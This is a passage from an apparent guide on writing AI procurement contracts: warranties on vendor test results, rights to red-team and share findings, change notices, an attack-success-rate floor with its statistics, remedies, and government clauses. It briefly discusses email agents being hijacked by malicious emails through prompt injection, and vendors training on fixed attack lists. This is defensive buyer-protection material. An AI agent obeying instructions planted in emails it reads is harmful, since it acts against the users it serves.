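Software companies have restricted tests of their products for decades. Oracle's licences barred customers from publishing benchmark results after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, reported unflattering ones in the 1980s. In 2003, a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using a similar ban, which it found deceptive. The Google and AWS clauses are milder, but a buyer still has to negotiate exceptions to them.

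Preview products come with even weaker terms. Google's liability for them is at most $25,000. AWS treats customers' observations about its previews as its own confidential information, so buyers cannot warn each other about weaknesses they find.

### Where to write a promise

A vendor's written answer to a buyer's request form may be unenforceable once the contract is signed. The 2025 OpenAI agreement replaced all earlier communications between the parties and voided any terms in the customer's own purchase order. But the order form took precedence over every other document, and OpenAI could not use a later update to change an order form that both sides had signed. Anthropic accepts other amendments to its terms only if they are in writing and signed by both parties.

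The buyer should therefore attach the completed request form to the signed order form as a schedule. In the sample clauses below, Schedule A contains the vendor's test results and configuration, and Schedule B contains a test protocol agreed by both sides. The clauses are plain-language starting points that a lawyer would have to adapt to the governing law and the rest of the contract.

### A warranty that the results are true

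> The Vendor warrants that the results in Schedule A are accurate, that it has left out no result from the same tests, and that it ran the tests on the configuration it will deliver, except for the differences listed in Schedule A.

Without the second promise, a vendor could quote the 0% from a card and omit the 95%. The third would require a vendor to say whether the product includes the safeguards used when a figure was measured.

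This warranty does not make a weak test stronger. OpenAI could probably have given it for the 0.963 without telling buyers anything more about the attacks. Vendors will also ask to limit the warranty to what they knew at the time, which is understandable because they make honest mistakes, as Anthropic did with its mislabelled thinking tests. But that limit gives them less reason to check their figures. A fair compromise is to keep the full warranty, give the vendor 30 days to correct an honest mistake, and let the buyer end the contract if the corrected figure would have changed its decision to buy.

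A firm that built its agent on another company's model can warrant only its own tests of the finished agent.

### A right to test and to share results

> The Customer or its contractor may test the safety and security of the Service on the accounts named in Schedule B. These tests do not breach the Vendor's usage rules. The Customer may share the results with its regulators, insurers, auditors and other buyers after giving the Vendor 30 days to fix any serious weakness.

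Without the second sentence, the right to test could conflict with the usage policy that the contract incorporates. The delay before sharing protects other customers by giving the vendor time to fix the vulnerability before a working attack circulates.

The clause binds only the company that signs it, so a buyer who uses a reseller may need the same clause from the developer and the cloud provider too.

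### Notice and new tests before a change

> The Vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing the model, its default settings or its safeguards in a way that could worsen a result in Schedule A. It will repeat the affected tests and send the results before the change takes effect. It may make an urgent security fix at once, and must then give notice within seven days.

Standard terms offer much less. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised to notify customers if an update materially reduced functionality, and they then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made a model easier to hijack would not clearly count as reducing functionality, though one that made it refuse more requests might. Customers could also leave if OpenAI materially weakened its security measures, but only within five business days of the update, even if they noticed the change later.

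The weak point of the model wording is "could worsen", because the vendor decides what qualifies. But vendors adjust their safeguards often, and if they had to report every adjustment, buyers would soon stop reading the notices. Google DeepMind released four versions of Flash between May and September, so a customer who took every update would have needed three rounds of tests in under four months.

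API customers can sometimes avoid this by staying on a fixed model version. The vendor may still change the classifiers around that version and will eventually retire it, so the clause should cover both.

### Outside reports and incidents

> On request, the Vendor will provide the latest report by any outside auditor or tester that covers the Service, including its scope, the problems it found and the Vendor's response.

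Vendors already share some of these reports. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to supply its latest security audit reports once a year, in confidence, and Anthropic offers SOC 2 Type II reports through its trust centre. Those reports cover the company's controls. The words "or tester" extend the duty to red-team reports, which vendors are more reluctant to share. The vendor might have promised the tester confidentiality, or might stop commissioning reports it would have to show customers. A summary written by the tester would be an acceptable substitute if the vendor could not edit it.

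> The Vendor will notify the Customer within 72 hours of learning that an attack or malfunction has exposed the Customer's data, or that an attack has succeeded against another customer in a way that could affect the Customer. The Vendor will keep the relevant logs for 90 days.

The second trigger is more valuable to the company with the email agent, because an attack that works on one mailbox is likely to work on others. It is also harder to enforce, because a hijacked agent sends messages with its ordinary permissions and the vendor may see nothing unusual. If the company built the mailbox connection itself, the evidence may be in its own logs, and the vendor would rely on the company to report the attack.

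### A performance floor

No vendor can keep a promise that no attack will succeed, because anyone with enough time and skill can find one that does, including by methods that did not exist when the parties signed. Nobody can verify the promise in advance either, because a test with no successful attacks cannot rule out rare ones. A vendor who accepted such a clause would have to raise its price to cover near-certain breaches or define "successful attack" so narrowly that the promise meant little.

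A safety claim is easier to enforce when the contract promises a measured rate under a named test protocol, because both sides know what counts as a success and either can repeat the test.

> Under the protocol in Schedule B, attacks will succeed in no more than 2% of scenarios. The Vendor is in breach if an agreed tester runs 300 scenarios, with one attempt in each, and attacks succeed in 11 or more. In the same test, the Service must complete at least 285 of the 300 ordinary tasks.

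The last sentence stops a vendor from meeting the floor with a system that blocks everything.

The limit is 11, even though 2% of 300 is only 6, because chance alone will sometimes produce more than 6 successes when the vendor has kept its promise. If the scenarios are independent and the true rate is exactly 2%, the probability of 11 or more successes is about 4%, so the limit protects the vendor from most unlucky results. The buyer could instead demand proof, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 2%. That term would allow at most one success.

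| True success rate | Chance of a breach with a limit of 11 | Chance of a breach with a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Below 0.1% | 80% |
| 2% | 4% | 98% |
| 4% | 66% | Above 99% |
| 6% | 97% | Above 99% |

A buyer choosing between candidates can reasonably demand the stricter proof, because it loses little by rejecting a good system. A vendor would be foolish to accept it as a contract term, since even a system twice as secure as promised would fail the test four times in five. Under the lenient limit, a system with double the promised rate would still pass about a third of the time. The parties can agree on a limit in between, or pay for more test scenarios, which makes both kinds of mistake rarer.

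A floor can also go out of date. If Schedule B contains a fixed list of attacks, the vendor can train on it, and attackers will move on to others. If it allows new attacks, the vendor is promising a result against attacks it has never seen. One solution is to apply the floor to a fixed list held by the tester and to run new attacks alongside it. If the vendor did poorly on the new attacks, it would have to produce a plan for fixing the weakness but would not be in breach.

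### Remedies

> After a breach of the floor, the Customer may suspend the Service and stop paying until a repeat test succeeds. The Vendor will also credit the Customer 25% of monthly fees for each month of use since the failed test. If no repeat test succeeds within 60 days, the Customer may end the contract for cause. The Vendor will refund prepaid fees and waive any remaining minimum commitment.

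Credits are the easiest remedy to obtain and usually the least useful. In the earlier example, the company expects 500 malicious emails a year, and each successful one costs $4,000. If the success rate rises from 1% to 3%, the expected loss grows by $40,000 a year, or about $3,300 a month. A 25% credit on a $3,000 fee would cover only $750 of that.

Suspending the agent is more useful, because it stops the losses. But this works only if the company can manage without the agent for a while, so staff need another way to answer the mail.

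How easily a customer can leave depends on other terms in the contract. Anthropic's customers can end its standard agreement at any time, so they need no special clause unless they have made a fixed commitment. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, any unpaid minimum commitment fell due at once when the contract ended, unless the customer had ended it for cause. A customer who left because of an unwelcome update might therefore have owed the full amount, which is why the model wording includes "for cause". Refunds also don't cover the cost of moving to another vendor.

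A buyer that wants to recover more than a year's fees for a broken promise in the schedules has to negotiate a higher liability cap. Disputes with both companies go to arbitration, which is usually private, so one customer's win may not help later customers.

### What public buyers require

Governments have written more AI contract terms than anyone else, but few of those terms concern safety figures.

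The European Commission supported a set of voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for the rest. In the full version, the supplier promises much of what the AI Act will require, and the parties write the expected level of accuracy into an annex. A public body can therefore get those protections by contract before the postponed legal duties apply. But the clauses supply no numbers or test method, and they leave liability and payment to the main contract.

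In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22. It told agencies to test proposed systems where practicable, to write contracts that let them keep monitoring performance, and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025 to address political bias in language models, made a model, system or data card part of the minimum documentation that agencies request. A vendor can meet that requirement with a card that contains whatever results it chose to include.

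The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has gone furthest. It published a first draft of an AI clause in March 2026 and a heavily revised one in June. Around the start of October, it issued the clause as a "deviation", which lets it use the terms before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

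The June draft contained several of the terms a private buyer would want, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It required contractors to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes, including a new model, and to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that might raise safety concerns. They also had to report incidents within 72 hours, provide daily updates after that, and keep logs for 90 days. GSA adopted some further comments before October, so contractors have to check each term against the issued wording.

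The draft also gave the government a right to run unannounced automated tests with its own benchmarks, which it could keep secret unless it used the results against the contractor. Private buyers are unlikely to get so strong a right to test. Secrecy prevents a contractor from training for the test, but it also prevents other preparation and makes it hard to tell whether the grader is sound. The tests covered only truthfulness and ideological neutrality, so an agent could pass them and still follow the instructions in every malicious email. The draft limited the consequences of failure by capping the costs of removing a failed system at a percentage of the contract's value. It also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) noted.

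Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses on AI that agencies can adapt. They cover subjects such as suppliers' own use of AI, record-keeping and human oversight. A 2025 UK procurement policy note on AI mainly covers disclosure, and gives public buyers sample questions about how bidders use AI.

| Terms | Status | Closest they come to a safety metric |
|---|---|---|
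| EU model clauses | Voluntary; updated March 2025 | Accuracy levels that the parties fill in |
| M-25-22 | Issued April 2025 | Testing and monitoring, with no set measure |
| M-26-04 | Issued December 2025 | Cards, whose contents the vendor chooses |
| GSA clause | In effect from 19 October 2026 | Secret government tests for bias, in the June draft |
| Australian model clauses | Optional | General duties, with no attack success rate |

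A private buyer could copy the notice periods from GSA and the accuracy annex from the EU clauses, but it would have to write its own minimum performance requirement.

### When a regulator challenged an error rate

A vendor's published figure can have legal consequences even if the contract never mentions it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold an AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals had used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, a claim that its summaries almost never contained serious invented statements.

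The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces settled in September 2024, denying wrongdoing and paying no penalty. For five years, however, it must either explain what any such metric in its marketing means and how it calculated the metric, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

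No hospital could easily have checked the original claim. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, and someone has to check each one against the patient's record. A hospital could have asked who had checked the summaries and what counted as a "severe" hallucination. Buyers can use a request form to ask the same questions about the judge and the sample.

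The US Federal Trade Commission has since brought similar cases. In 2025 it acted against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the commission, an independent test found 53% accuracy on general text, because the developer had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing. The advertised figure did not hold for customers because they used the tool on text unlike the test material. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

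In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv had overstated how well its AI-assisted security scanners detected weapons. The settlement gave some schools the option to cancel their contracts. A better contract would have included that right from the start.

None of these cases concerned prompt injection, but the reasoning does not depend on the kind of figure. A clause that replaces earlier communications can stop a customer from suing over an advertisement, but it does not bind an attorney general. However, cases brought by attorneys general are slow and rare, and a buyer cannot decide when one begins. In its case against Pieces, Texas obtained better information for future customers but no money for existing ones.

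### Who can get these terms

The company with the email agent would probably get few of these clauses from a large developer. If it buys online, it accepts the standard terms. It can still keep a dated copy of the card, choose a fixed model version where the vendor offers one, request the audit reports, and avoid a long commitment. A smaller firm that sells finished email agents may negotiate more, because each customer matters more to it. But that firm's promises are worth only what it could afford to pay if it broke them, and its own contract with the developer is the standard one.

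A small buyer with little leverage should use it to get notice of changes and the right to end the contract without penalty. The vendor loses almost nothing by agreeing to these terms unless the product gets worse. A performance floor requires a tester, a protocol and a vendor willing to be tested, so it suits a large purchase or a group of buyers. The GovAI Coalition's member agencies, for instance, could agree on one Schedule B and ask every vendor to meet it. Each vendor would then run one test for hundreds of possible customers.

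A government can make accepting its terms a condition of keeping a contract. In April, the law firm Bradley (2026) expected that companies already on GSA's purchasing schedule would have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts. GSA's March draft would have let the government use a system for any lawful purpose and would have banned foreign AI components outright. After industry objected, GSA dropped the first demand and softened the second. The requirement for unbiased output became stricter over the same period, so vendors' pressure did not weaken every term.

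Critics argue that heavy contract terms favour the largest vendors, which can spread their lawyers and testing staff over many contracts. GSA's clause gives this argument some support. Pullin and colleagues observed that the June draft still left contractors responsible for AI providers that they might have no contract with, and that might not know they were supporting federal work. A small contractor can hardly make OpenAI or Google change how they operate. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also called some of the draft's obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked for a phased timetable.

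But the largest companies did not act as though the clause would help them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to parts of the June draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The burden also depends on the kind of term. Duties that cover the whole supply chain are hardest on small firms, which cannot control their suppliers. A test of the finished product measures only how that product behaves, so a small vendor with a well-restricted agent could do better on it than a large vendor. If the buyer or a group of buyers pays the tester, the cost need not keep small vendors out.
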